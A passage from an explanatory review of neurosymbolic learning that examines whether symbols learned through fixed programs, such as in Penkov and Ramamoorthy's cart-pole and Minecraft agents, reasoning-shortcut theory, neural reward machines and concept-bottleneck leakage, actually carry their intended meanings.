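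The trained agent's angle symbol may have included some velocity while its velocity symbol was mostly noise, which would reconcile the results. The agent's network received four frames, which contain information about movement. Since 7.07/30.74 is 0.23, an angle output equal to φ + 0.23ω, roughly where the pole will be 0.23 seconds later, would give the program the same sum as a correct angle and a correct angular velocity. A smaller lead, too slight to notice in a plot, might be enough to keep the pole up. Testing this explanation would require checking whether the errors in the angle output rise and fall with the true angular velocity.

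### Comparison with a network that had no program

To find out whether the program had shaped the symbols, Penkov and Ramamoorthy trained a β-VAE on images from 100 episodes in which their agent controlled the cart. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns, without rewards or a task, to compress each image into a few noisy numbers and redraw the image from them. β sets the strength of a penalty that encourages the numbers to vary independently. Setting it above 1 is meant to make each number capture a separate feature of the scene.

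The β-VAE read the images with the same network design. Its numbers captured some of the cart's state, but much less precisely than the perception network's did. It missed the velocities too, and its low variances made the wrong values look certain. The β-VAE did worse even though its test was easier, since linear regression could combine its numbers in any proportions, while the perception network's outputs could only be rotated and scaled.

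The comparison is less informative about the β-VAE as its designers intended it, because the plotted results use β = 0.1. Higher values penalized dependence too strongly for a system in which position and angle move together. The training images also came from an agent that was already good at balancing, so the pole's lean probably changed few pixels, and getting it wrong would have added little to the reconstruction error. Penkov (2019), in *Learning Structured Task Related Abstractions*, the doctoral thesis that includes these experiments, concludes that programs are "in fact necessary" for learning task-related abstractions. Outperforming one alternative cannot establish that, but it does suggest that learning through the program produced more useful symbols than learning to redraw the images.

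### Why random goals pin down position

The symbols can be checked more directly in the grid task, where the true column, row and heading are also whole numbers and need no alignment. Penkov and Ramamoorthy compared the symbols with the true values over 1,000 episodes and drew a *confusion matrix* for each symbol, a table with a row for each true value and a column for each predicted value. Correct predictions fall on the diagonal. If the network had numbered the columns from right to left, the results would lie on the opposite diagonal. If it had merged columns 1 and 2, two rows of the table would look alike.

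The matrices showed that the network had mostly learned the intended meanings, though it made some errors, especially in the heading. This is much stronger evidence than the cart-pole result because the number in the column slot matched the actual column without any conversion.

The changing goals explain much of the difference. If the goal were always in column 3, an agent in column 1 or column 2 would have to move right, so the network could merge the two columns without causing wrong moves. When the goal is in column 2, the two columns require different actions, because an agent in column 2 must not move further right. Any two squares require different actions when one of them is the goal.

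The program also receives the goal in the grid's true coordinates, which rules out a consistent renumbering. Suppose the network numbers the five columns from right to left and the goal is in column 5. An agent in column 4 appears to be in column 2, so the planner moves it right, to the goal. The agent now appears to be in column 1, so the planner tries to move it right again and never detects that it has reached the goal.

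Even so, an error in the position affects the reward only some of the time. A network that mistakes column 1 for column 2 still produces a useful move whenever the goal is in column 3, 4 or 5. Penkov attributes the network's imperfect accuracy on positions to this, because the planner treats one and two squares to the left of the goal alike. Penkov suggests training one network on several tasks, each with its own program, but does not settle how to choose tasks whose updates do not conflict.

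The reward depends on the heading less often. Since the agent need not face the way it moves and can make any turn in one step, a route takes up to eight moves but never more than one turn. If the starting pose and goal are uniformly random, the average is 3.2 moves and 0.75 turns. A wrong turn also lowers the reward by only 0.5, and the agent then gets a new image and a new plan. The reward of 5 for the right heading provides a signal from which the network can eventually learn it, but an agent can do well while misreading the heading fairly often.

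### Training without the decoder

The symbols' accuracy could also have come from the decoder, which redraws the image from the symbols. Penkov and Ramamoorthy repeated both Minecraft tasks without it. The agents still learned, although their reward varied more during training. On the pose task, the network estimated the position slightly more accurately than with the decoder, and the heading less accurately.

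One possible explanation is that the network learns position from reward and heading from reconstruction. The goals depend on position often enough for the network to learn it without reconstruction. They rarely depend on heading, but heading is visible in the image, so the network must encode it for the decoder to draw the agent correctly. The ablation also shows that the network can learn the intended position from rewards and a program alone, at least when the goals vary and are given in true coordinates.

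A trained decoder can draw scenes from symbols that a person chooses. Penkov and Ramamoorthy gave the decoder a sequence of poses along a path, and it produced almost perfect images of the agent. The one visible fault is in the image for the fifth step. They describe it as a minor artefact related to orientation, while Penkov says more directly that the agent faces the wrong way.

These images are more useful for inspecting the symbols than as proof that no prior inspection is needed. The paper presents them as such proof, on the grounds that the program has already given the symbols their meaning. The decoder learned from the network's own symbols, so if the network had swapped rows and columns, asking for column 5, row 1 would have produced a picture of the agent in column 1, row 5. Anyone could spot that error without labels, but a few sample images can't show how often the network misreads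 a scene.

### Two unknown positions in the wood task

In the last task, the agent has to find a block of wood and pick it up for a reward of 5. It must stand next to the block and face it, and each attempt succeeds only half the time. No plan of fixed length can guarantee success, so the agent keeps trying by planning again at every step. The five symbols are the agent's column, row and heading, and the block's column and row.

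This small change removes the goal coordinates supplied from outside the network, which had fixed the meaning of position in the pose task. The network now has to supply both the agent's position and the block's, and the planner's route depends only on the distance and direction between them. If the agent is in column 3 and the block is in column 5 of the same row, the planner moves the agent right whether the network reports columns 3 and 5 or columns 1 and 3.

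The edges of the grid do not rule out such errors. A network could output columns as if every scene had been shifted left until either the agent or the block touched column 1. These numbers would always lie between 1 and 5, and the gap between the agent and the block would always be correct. The agent would still move closer to the block with each step, collect the wood and earn full reward, but the symbol for the agent's column would no longer give its actual column. Penkov and Ramamoorthy call the problem ill-posed because there is no fixed frame of reference.

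They solved this problem by reusing the network from the pose task, which had already learned the agent's true coordinates. They added a second network to locate the block and passed both sets of symbols to the planner. Fixing the agent's coordinates also determines the block's. If the first network correctly outputs column 3 and the block is two columns to the right, the second must output column 5, or the planner will eventually send the agent to the wrong place.

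The pose network had never seen a block of wood, so it also needed further training. Penkov and Ramamoorthy trained the two networks together, but gave the pose network a much lower learning rate to keep it from losing what it had learned. This should also have helped keep the coordinates stable. The frame of reference depended on the pose network changing little, because reward would not have corrected a gradual shift that affected both networks equally.

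The agent reached optimal performance in under 3,000 iterations, but this doesn't show whether the coordinates stayed in place, since shifted ones would have earned the same reward. The paper has no confusion matrices for the block's position. The main evidence is that the decoder drew realistic scenes when given chosen positions for the agent and the block. In one scene, it correctly drew one object partly hidden behind another. Penkov notes that these pictures had more blurry areas and other faults than those from the pose task. They support the intended reading of the symbols, but only for a handful of scenes.

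The paper also does not report trying to train both networks from scratch. Such an agent might have learned to collect the wood while producing coordinates that could not be read as actual positions. Reusing the pose network was necessary to give the symbols their meaning, but the experiment does not show whether the agent needed it to earn the reward.

### The baselines and the simulators

The cart-pole comparison is the fairest of the three. The baseline's last layer computes a weighted sum and turns it into the probability of a push, so it has nearly the same form as the program. The program's main advantage is that its four gains are already correct. With that head start, the agent needed a little under half as many iterations as the baseline, though its reward varied more. Penkov and Ramamoorthy suggest that the fixed program speeds up learning but restricts the values the network can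 usefully output, making those values harder to reach by random updates.

The gap on the pose task is at least fifteenfold, but the agents also started with very different information. The planner had built-in knowledge of the grid and received the goal as exact numbers. The baseline received the goal only as an arrow in the image, so it had to learn from rewards alone how to read two poses and navigate between them. A baseline that received the goal's coordinates as numbers would have shown how much of the gap came from the planner.

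In the wood task, the agent with the program started with a network already trained on another task, while the baseline learned from scratch. A fairer baseline would have kept its own image-processing layers from the pose task. The result shows that a perception network can be reused on a second task, but without that comparison it does not show that named symbols transfer better than ordinary learned features.

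The simulated world also makes perception unusually easy. The pose task has only 100 possible poses and the images contain no random noise, so the network could succeed by memorizing about 100 images. The 1,000 test episodes would have shown it images it had already seen many times, so the confusion matrices don't measure how well it would read unfamiliar ones. The wood task has about 2,400 combinations of pose and block position, which is still few enough for training to cover a large share of them.

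Penkov describes the experiments as "a small set of synthetic tasks" and lists several obstacles to using the method elsewhere. Camera images of a real cart would be noisy, and the controller would have to suit the actual machine instead of an idealized model. Reinforcement learning would need an impractical number of trials on real equipment, so Penkov recommends learning from demonstrations or training in simulation first. The symbols also form a list of fixed length. A scene with an unknown number of wooden blocks would need a list that can grow, and the program would have to handle blocks that the network detects by mistake.

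## Why success at the task leaves the symbols ambiguous

The grid agent could not merge two columns without losing reward, because its goals kept changing. In the wood task, all the coordinates could have shifted together without losing reward. One could have worked out both facts before training by listing the wrong groundings that still lead to the right outputs. The theory of reasoning shortcuts formalizes such lists. Researchers developed it for classifiers, in which the program turns symbols into a label, but most of it also applies to agents if "label" is replaced with "action".

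### Counting the maps that fit

Let g be the true values of the symbols for an observation, such as "pedestrian, no red light". Suppose the network outputs the same symbols for every observation with the same g, and call that output α(g). If the network labels every observation correctly, then α(g) = g for every g, so α is the *identity map*.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, use such maps to count reasoning shortcuts. With ρ for the task program as before, a shortcut is any α other than the identity for which

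ρ(α(g)) = ρ(g) for every g in the training data.

This leads to a formula for the number of shortcuts:

number of shortcuts = Σ 1[ρ(α(g)) = ρ(g) for every g in the training data] − 1.

The sum runs over every map the network can learn. The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the final −1 removes the identity. The 2023 paper counts the identity, so its totals are one higher. For an agent, the formula gives a minimum, because two different actions can earn the same reward.

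The sum is easy to calculate if the data include every setting and the network can learn any map. When M settings lead to the same output, each can map to any of the M, which gives M^M possibilities for that output. Multiplying these counts across all outputs gives the sum.

The rule that stops a car if `pedestrian` or `red_light` is on has four possible combinations of symbols. Only the combination with both symbols off lets the car go, so the network must report it correctly. The other three all stop the car, so the network can report any of them as any other without changing what the car does. This gives 1 × 3³ = 27 maps from true to reported combinations, of which 26 are shortcuts. One shortcut swaps the two symbols. Another turns on `red_light` for either hazard and never turns on `pedestrian`. More driving scenes would not eliminate any of the 26, because the calculation already assumes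 that the data include every combination.

The swap becomes dangerous when the rule changes. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the network in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. If someone is crossing and there is no red light, the network outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian", so the program lets the ambulance drive on. If the light is red and nobody is on the road, the network outputs "pedestrian" and the ambulance stops unnecessarily.

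If the training data had included emergencies, and the program had received correct information about when they occurred, only four of the 27 maps would have fitted. All four report pedestrians correctly, and red lights correctly when the road is clear. They differ only in whether they report a red light when a pedestrian is present.

In digit addition, shortcuts can arise because there are too few examples. In a case from the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, the network receives pictures of a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and pictures of a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. It could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 maps fit the two examples, and 59 are wrong.

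### Renaming and collapse

Some wrong maps keep different things apart but give them the wrong names. Others give several things the same symbol, which is called *collapse*. Of the 60 digit maps, 36 keep the four digits apart and 24 merge at least two. For example, reading 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 gets both sums right but merges 2 with 5.

A person with a few labelled images can repair a renaming by matching each symbol to its digit. This does not work for a collapse, because the symbols no longer distinguish the merged digits. According to the 2026 overview, trained networks often collapse many settings onto a few.

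When there are several symbols, a map can lose no information and still be hard to repair. Suppose the driving network reports "pedestrian only" as "both", "both" as "red light only", and "red light only" as "pedestrian only". Then `red_light` turns on exactly when there is a pedestrian, so renaming it would fix it. But `pedestrian` turns on when there is exactly one hazard, which doesn't correspond to either hazard alone. To find out whether there is a red light, someone would have to decode the two symbols together.

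### Four influences on the count

The formula depends on the program, the cases in the data, the condition a map must satisfy, and the set of maps the network can learn. Changing any of these can add or remove shortcuts.

Marconato and colleagues show the effect of the program by comparing Y = A or B, which has the same structure as the driving rule, with Y = 2A + B. If A and B can each be 0 or 1, 2A + B has a different value for each of the four settings. When the data include all four, a network whose outputs are all correct must therefore also have correct symbols.

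In the grid task with one fixed goal, more than 10^100 maps would give the same actions as the identity. Letting the goal be any of the 100 poses rules out every map except the identity.

Extra cases can also remove the ambiguity. In the digit example, adding the case 5 + 5 = 10 forces the network to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4 as well, which leaves six of the 60 maps. Then adding 5 + 3 = 8 forces it to read 3 and 2 correctly, which leaves only the identity map.

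The condition in the formula requires only correct outputs, but a training objective can require more. If a decoder must also be able to redraw the digits from the network's symbols, the 24 maps that merge digits no longer satisfy the objective. The other 36 still do, because a decoder can learn to draw a 2 whenever it receives the symbol 4.

A network's design limits which maps it can learn. The "exclusive or" (XOR) of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Each answer comes from two settings of the bits, so an unrestricted network can learn 2² × 2² = 16 maps that give the right answers, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the same network reads each bit separately, the only shortcut is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. Researchers call this separate reading *disentanglement*.

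The training method isn't on the list because it makes little difference. Marconato and colleagues prove that DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and the *semantic loss* (a training penalty for predictions that break the rules) all have the same shortcuts if we consider only maps that assign definite symbols to each input.

Many shortcuts come from symmetries in the program. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats each training case as a constraint on the map and examines whether exactly one map satisfies them all. If the constraints form unconnected groups, as in the two digit sums above, symbols can swap within one group without affecting the other.

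The 2026 overview notes that for the answers to determine what the symbols mean, it is necessary but not sufficient that swapping any two symbol values changes some answers. Suppose a program adds two numbers from 0 to 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 4. Swapping any two values changes some answers. But exchanging 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 at the same time adds 2 to each number, modulo 4, so every answer stays the same.

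### Tasks that depend on the past

In some tasks, the current image does not show how much the agent has done. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) studies agents on a small, Minecraft-inspired grid that contains a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a lava cell. One task is to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order. An image of the agent at the door does not show whether it has already visited the other two.

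The missing information comes from an *automaton*, a set of states with rules for moving between them. For this task it has eight states, one for each combination of places already visited. At every step it receives one of five symbols (pickaxe, gem, door, lava or empty cell) and updates its state. States with fewer visits remaining have higher rewards. A person supplies the automaton, but the agent has no labels linking the symbols to what it observes.

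A *neural reward machine* connects a perception network to a relaxed version of the automaton that assigns a probability to each state. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learns to choose actions based on the observation and these probabilities. Every 120 episodes, the training code also adjusts the perception network so that the automaton's predicted rewards match those the agent received.

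In a neural reward machine, the fixed program tracks progress and another neural network chooses the actions, whereas in Penkov and Ramamoorthy's agents the program chose every action. Even someone who could read the machine's symbols perfectly would therefore learn only which visits the agent has recorded, not why it took a particular action, such as turning left.

These agents earned almost as much reward as agents that were given the correct symbols. Agents with a general-purpose neural memory instead of an automaton usually did much worse. So the automaton helped, but the rewards do not show whether the network learned the intended symbols.

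With five symbols there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible maps. Umili and colleagues found that 24 of them, including the identity, preserve every reward in the three-visit task. The number follows from the structure of the task:

- The pickaxe, lava and door must map to those same three symbols, since each first visit has to count as progress. No two of them can share a symbol, or the second visit would not count. This leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 arrangements.
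- The gem and the empty cell must map to symbols that never count as progress. Each can be either "gem" or "empty cell", which gives 2 × 2 = 4 arrangements.

The total is 6 × 4 = 24. Umili and colleagues calculated totals for eight tasks, in which a, b, c and d stand for different symbols. The last column of the table gives the number of maps that keep all five symbols distinct, calculated by the same reasoning.

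| Task | Maps that preserve every reward | Maps that also keep all symbols apart |
|---|---|---|
| Visit a and b | 54 | 12 |
| Visit a, b and c | 24 | 12 |
| Visit a, then b | 27 | 6 |
| Visit a, then b; also visit c | 4 | 2 |
| Visit a and b; avoid c | 8 | 4 |
| Visit a and b; avoid c and d | 8 | 4 |
| Visit a, then b; avoid c | 4 | 2 |
| Visit a, then b; avoid c and d | 4 | 2 |

The average is 27.3 ± 17.8 for the four tasks that only involve visits, and 6 ± 2 for the four that also have something to avoid. Umili and colleagues call these numbers "relatively low", while the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, which Umili co-wrote, calls the number of shortcuts for such tasks "extremely high". Which description fits depends on the purpose. An average of 27.3 is less than 1% of 3,125, so the rewards rule out nearly all the wrong maps, which is good for training. But someone who wants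 to rely on the names needs every wrong map ruled out, and the three-visit task leaves 23. Umili and colleagues do not report symbol accuracy, so we can't tell from their results which of the 24 maps the networks learned.

Half of the 24 maps merge the gem with the empty cell, although the overview also states that these shortcuts only rename symbols and never merge them. This merger does not affect the task, because neither symbol matters to it. But when the agent must avoid both c and d, the network can merge two hazards that do matter to the task.

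All these totals assume that training includes every possible sequence of symbols, but an agent learns only from the sequences its own moves produce. Suppose it always crosses some empty cells, visits the pickaxe, the lava and the door in that order, and never steps on the gem. The gem could then map to any of the five symbols, and 6 × 2 × 5 = 60 maps would fit its experience. An agent that quickly finds a good route may therefore learn less about its symbols than one that keeps exploring.

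### When correct outputs guarantee correct symbols

Networks usually produce probabilities, so a count of definite maps might miss some shortcuts. A network could, for instance, divide its probability between two wrong settings. The 2026 overview presents a theorem that covers these cases as well. If the number of definite shortcuts is zero, any network that fits the data perfectly must have the true symbols, provided that:

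- the true symbols contain everything in the observation that affects the output, and the program is correct;
- each observation has exactly one correct setting;
- the program gives exactly one output for each setting;
- dividing probability between settings with different outputs always makes the program less certain of its output.

The last condition is called *extremality*, and DeepProbLog satisfies it. If a network gives equal probability to two settings whose sums are 1 and 2, neither sum can have a probability above 0.5. The result also assumes unlimited data and a finite list of settings, so it does not cover the cart-pole agent, whose velocity symbols did not match the true velocities.

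If at least two definite maps fit, DeepProbLog generally also has mixtures of them that fit equally well. The uncertainty in such a mixture could warn people about the ambiguous symbols. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as giving equal probability to all settings that fit the data equally well. But most of these networks predict each symbol independently. If the driving network gave `pedestrian` and `red_light` a probability of 0.5 each, there would be a 25% chance that both were off, and the car would sometimes drive on when it should stop. To fit the data, the network has to settle on one reading even though nothing in the data favours it, so a confident symbol may be no more reliable than an uncertain one.

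According to a result the overview credits to Yang and colleagues (2024), some network can get every output right while giving the true symbols a probability arbitrarily close to zero. This holds if any output in the data is compatible with more than one setting and the network can learn any map. Training won't necessarily find such a network, but output accuracy alone cannot put any limit on the symbol error.

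Restricting the network can limit this ambiguity. Wang and colleagues (2023) studied inputs made of k similar parts, such as pictures of digits, with one network reading each part separately. They require that when all the parts have the same value, the program gives a different output for each value. Addition meets this condition because 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 differ, but XOR does not because 0, 0 and 1, 1 both give 0.

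When a program passes, the symbol error goes to zero as the output error does, but it can be as large as a constant times the k-th root of the output error. For two digits, an output error of 1% is compatible with a symbol error of about 10% if the constant is near 1. A misread digit does not always make the output wrong, because an error in the other digit can cancel it. The output is certain to be wrong when both pictures contain the same digit and the network misreads them in the same way, but this may happen only rarely.

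The number of examples needed to guarantee a symbol error below ε grows at least as fast as 1/ε^k, where k is the number of parts. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many examples with two parts, but about 256 times as many with eight. The theorem also assumes that a network of the chosen design can fit the data perfectly. If the program fails the test, a network can get every output right even though all its symbols are wrong.

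Even without shortcuts, some symbols may be much harder to learn than others. In an example the overview takes from Tsamoura and colleagues (2025), the output is the larger of two digits. An answer of 0 means both digits are 0, while an answer of 9 means only that at least one of them is 9. If all ten answers are equally common, 0 is the easiest digit to learn. But if the digits are equally common, the answer is 0 in only one case in 100, and 9 becomes easier. A network can therefore have high average accuracy and still often get one symbol wrong.

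### Measured symbol accuracy

Marconato and colleagues tested in 2023 whether trained networks learn shortcuts in practice. They began with two tasks, the XOR of three bits and the sum of two handwritten digits, using training data that included every combination. For each method, they trained new networks until 30 of them fitted the data almost perfectly. On XOR, all of these networks had learned a shortcut. On addition, the share that had was 96.7% with DeepProbLog, 82.9% with the semantic loss and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks.

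When the researchers made the networks read each part separately, all these figures fell to zero. The theory explains this result for networks that read every part in the same way. Such a network would get the XOR wrong if it flipped all three bits, and if it misread a digit, it would get the wrong sum for two copies of that digit.

Reading each digit separately did not remove the ambiguity when the training data left out some combinations. In one data set, training used only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Each pair had two even digits or two odd ones, so a network could swap even digits for odd ones and still get the sums right, just as 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 are both 12. Another data set had only three pairs, and the network had to give their sum or their product. Each table entry gives the F1 score for the outputs, then for the symbols. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both misses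 and false alarms.

| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, only even or only odd pairs | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Sums, three pairs | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Products, three pairs | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |

The Logic Tensor Networks result in the first row is the clearest example of a shortcut, with nearly perfect sums and almost no correct digits. The semantic loss has similar scores, but it is less like a two-part agent because its output comes from an extra neural layer that can compensate for bad symbols. Where the output scores are well below 100, the networks had not fully solved the task, so ambiguity may not be the only cause of the wrong symbols. But it was clearly a major cause, because every symbol score rose to at least 98 when the networks had to give both the sum and the product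 of the same three pairs.

The researchers chose these data sets to study shortcuts, so the near-zero scores do not show how common shortcuts are elsewhere. A more realistic test used BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no symbols and four possible actions. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for symbols. For certain actions, it collapsed severely and gave every scene the same set of symbols.

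Part of the symbol error came from the difficulty of the images. Even a network trained directly on symbol labels scored only 60.3 on the symbols, so about 21 points of the shortfall may be due to learning from actions alone. The network trained on labels did worse on the actions, however, scoring 64.8. A model with better symbols can therefore make worse driving decisions, and choosing a model by its action score may mean choosing the less readable one.

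Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) later made such comparisons easier by releasing rsbench, a suite of tasks for studying shortcuts. In these tasks the true symbols always determine the right output, so missing symbols cannot explain a network's wrong output. But Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to say how often shortcuts occur in real applications.

### Confusions that do not matter

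One could object that many shortcuts are harmless. Marconato and colleagues agree that shortcuts are not a problem if people only want accurate outputs that follow the rules. For example, a car that must stop for any obstacle does not need to distinguish between kinds of obstacle. Labeling symbols costs money, which would be wasted on distinctions that nobody will use.

The driving example partly supports this. After the emergency rule removed all but four maps, the only remaining confusion was whether there was a red light as well as a pedestrian. Neither rule depends on this, so the car and the ambulance would both behave correctly. An engineer who cares only about those two rules doesn't need to resolve the confusion.

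But following the rules is not always enough. The ambulance that drove towards the pedestrian obeyed its emergency rule, given the symbols it had.

Whether a confusion matters therefore depends on all the ways people will use the symbols, including ways nobody planned when training the network. An accident investigator might want to know whether the car had detected the red light behind the pedestrian. All four remaining maps produce the same driving, but only the correct one always gives the investigator a true answer.

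## What changes when the program is softened or learned

The driving program in the earlier examples applies a fixed rule to two symbols, each either on or off. The symbols may be wrong, but they are the only information from the image that can affect the car's action.

This guarantee depends on each symbol taking one of a few definite values and on the rule staying fixed. Designers often drop one or both conditions, because smooth values are easier to train and the right rule may not be known.

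### Leakage through numerical values

Suppose the network passes on a probability for `red_light`, and for scenes with a red light it outputs 0.62 if the road is wet and 0.58 if it is dry. Whether this leakage matters depends on what receives the number:

- A fixed program that checks whether the value is above 0.5 acts the same way in both scenes.
- An agent that draws each symbol at random, as the grid agent does, turns `red_light` on 62% of the time on wet roads and 58% on dry ones. Each draw still fully explains the action that follows it, and the wet road shows up only in the frequencies.
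- A learned stage can calculate 50 × (value − 0.6), which gives 1 on a wet road and −1 on a dry one. The logistic function turns these into probabilities of 73% and 27%. The car could use them to decide whether to brake early, although no symbol mentions the road surface.

Most research on leakage concerns *concept bottleneck models*, classifiers in which a network predicts named concepts and is usually trained with symbol labels. A second stage then predicts the answer from those concepts. This stage is usually learned, so not all of the findings apply to agents with a fixed program.

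In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to give the probabilities that a handwritten digit was a 4 and that it was a 5. None of the images showed a 4 or a 5. They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones, using only the two probabilities. Both probabilities should have been zero for every image, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

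This was possible because the probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how far the image is from the network's boundary between 4s and other digits, so it roughly indicates what the image looks like. The first network was not trained to pass on this information, since its training did not include the odd-or-even task. The second network learned to use it during training, so the result depends on a learned second stage. A fixed program that rounded the probabilities would presumably have gotten "no" and "no" every time.

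Training both stages together creates an incentive to encode extra information in the symbols. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the network had symbols for only two of them. A classifier that received the true values of those two facts scored 0.875, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model scored 0.999 because its two symbols also carried information about the third fact. Adding an unlabelled slot for the third fact did not solve the problem, because the slot did not consistently capture that fact.

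A fixed program does not remove this incentive. If the correct action in training is to stop for cyclists, but the program has no symbol for them, the network can do better by turning on `pedestrian` when it sees a cyclist. The program still uses the symbol as written, but the symbol now covers cyclists as well as pedestrians.

### Measuring leakage

Leakage can occur even when every symbol rounds to the correct value. Suppose `red_light` is 0.9 when there is a red light, 0.4 when there is only a pedestrian, and 0.1 when the road is clear. Rounding always gives the right symbol, but the unrounded number alone is enough to determine whether the car should stop.

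Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this with a *concepts-task leakage* score. For a symbol with true value c and learned value ĉ, and a correct answer y, the score is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y)).

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is the *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If each hazard independently appears in half of all scenes, knowing the true value of `red_light` removes 38% of the uncertainty about whether to stop. Knowing the leaky value removes all of it, so the score is 0.62. A companion score measures how much more information two learned symbols carry about each other than their true values do.

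A model can leak information even when its concepts and answers are accurate. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that each predicted about 99% of both concepts and answers correctly. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model lost no accuracy, while the other scored 30 percentage points below what the true concepts allow. In another pair, both models predicted concepts and answers perfectly, but the shortfall was 67 points for one and zero for the other. The second stages of the worse models had learned to rely on information that the true concepts did not contain. Across eight data sets, the correlation between the leakage score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

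The scores were close to zero for models that used on-or-off concepts and trained the two stages separately. Rounding alone can greatly reduce leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested data sets in which the concepts carry no information about the answer. Models that passed on probabilities still scored well, but rounding brought their accuracy down to about 50%, as it should have. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that rounding can also discard details that are useful for the task.

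A low leakage score can mean that a model bypasses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found scores between 0.05 and 0.11 for three of them, but only 0.002 for the fourth, ECBM. ECBM's score is low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A fixed program that receives only symbols prevents this bypass.

### Deliberate leakage

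*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is. On a bird-identification task with only 22 concepts, a model designed to prevent leakage named the right species 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 additional unlabelled values reached 73.3%. Its training penalized wrong answers given after all 22 concepts had been set to their true values. On average, 4.3 of the five inputs it weighted most heavily for each species were also in the top five for the model designed to prevent leakage. When it was trained without the penalty, only 2.0 were.

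So the leaky model used the named concepts in much the same way and did better. But a reader can't tell what the other 500 values contributed to a particular answer. For an agent, such values would remove the guarantee that the symbols fully explain the action.

Espinosa Zarlenga proposes two conditions for harmless leakage. The extra values must contain everything relevant that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept must stay in that concept's own slot. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that replacing a wrong concept with the true one can still increase the error by any amount, even when the second condition holds exactly and the first almost exactly. They also find that Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty reduces the harm when people correct every concept, but not reliably when they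 correct only some.

With a fixed program, correcting every symbol produces the right action, provided that the program is right and the symbols cover everything that matters. Correcting only some of them can be dangerous. For example, a driving network might have swapped its symbols for "pedestrian" and "red light", so that it labels a lone pedestrian "red light". If someone sees that there is no red light and turns that symbol off, both symbols are off and the car doesn't stop for the pedestrian.

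### Softened rules

Relaxation was used earlier to pass gradients through fixed rules, but it also lets training change the rules. In *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks*, Graf and Emami (2024) describe the resulting trade-off as "the more learnable, the less interpretable". They base this on their experience with simulated heating and cooling systems, not on tests of how well people understood the rules.

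An ordinary decision tree checks one condition at a time, such as whether the electricity price is above 1.5. In Graf and Emami's soft trees, each check compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold and gives a number between 0 and 1. Every branch then contributes to the action, so a reader can't follow a single path.

A sharpness setting, γ, determines how close the answers come to a plain yes or no. (Its inverse is often called the *temperature*.) When the program asks whether the price is above 1.5, a price of 2.5 gives an answer of 0.73 with γ = 1 and 0.99995 with γ = 10. The sharper answer is easier to read, but its slope at that price is more than 400 times smaller, so training gets almost no guidance from it.

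One solution is to start with soft rules and sharpen them during training. Graf and Emami did this with logical neural networks, in which "and" and "or" have adjustable weights. The weights settled at 0 or 1, which gave exact rules such as "cool if it is hot and power is cheap" and discarded inputs that the researchers had filled with random values. However, the researchers had designed the problem so that a simple rule of this kind would work best.

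Another solution is to round the weights after training. This worked for soft trees that started from a hand-written rule and stayed close to it, but not for those that started from random weights. Rounding can also change decisions. If "and" means multiplication, two symbols with a value of 0.7 each give 0.49, which counts as false. Rounding the symbols first makes both true, so the result is also true.

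### Symbols and rules that are wrong together

When the program is learned too, errors in the rules can compensate for errors in the symbols. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) calls this a *joint reasoning shortcut*. In its example, a system sees two handwritten digits and must say whether their sum is odd. The training pairs contain two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. The network could learn to output 1 for odd digits and 0 for even ones, while the program learns to subtract the second symbol from the first.

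| Digits | Symbols | Result of subtraction | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 (even) |
| 7, 3 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 (even) |
| 7, 4 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 (odd) |
| 4, 7 (not in training) | 0, 1 | −1 | 1 (odd) |

The definition leaves out harmless renamings, in which the network relabels the symbols and the program exactly reverses the change.

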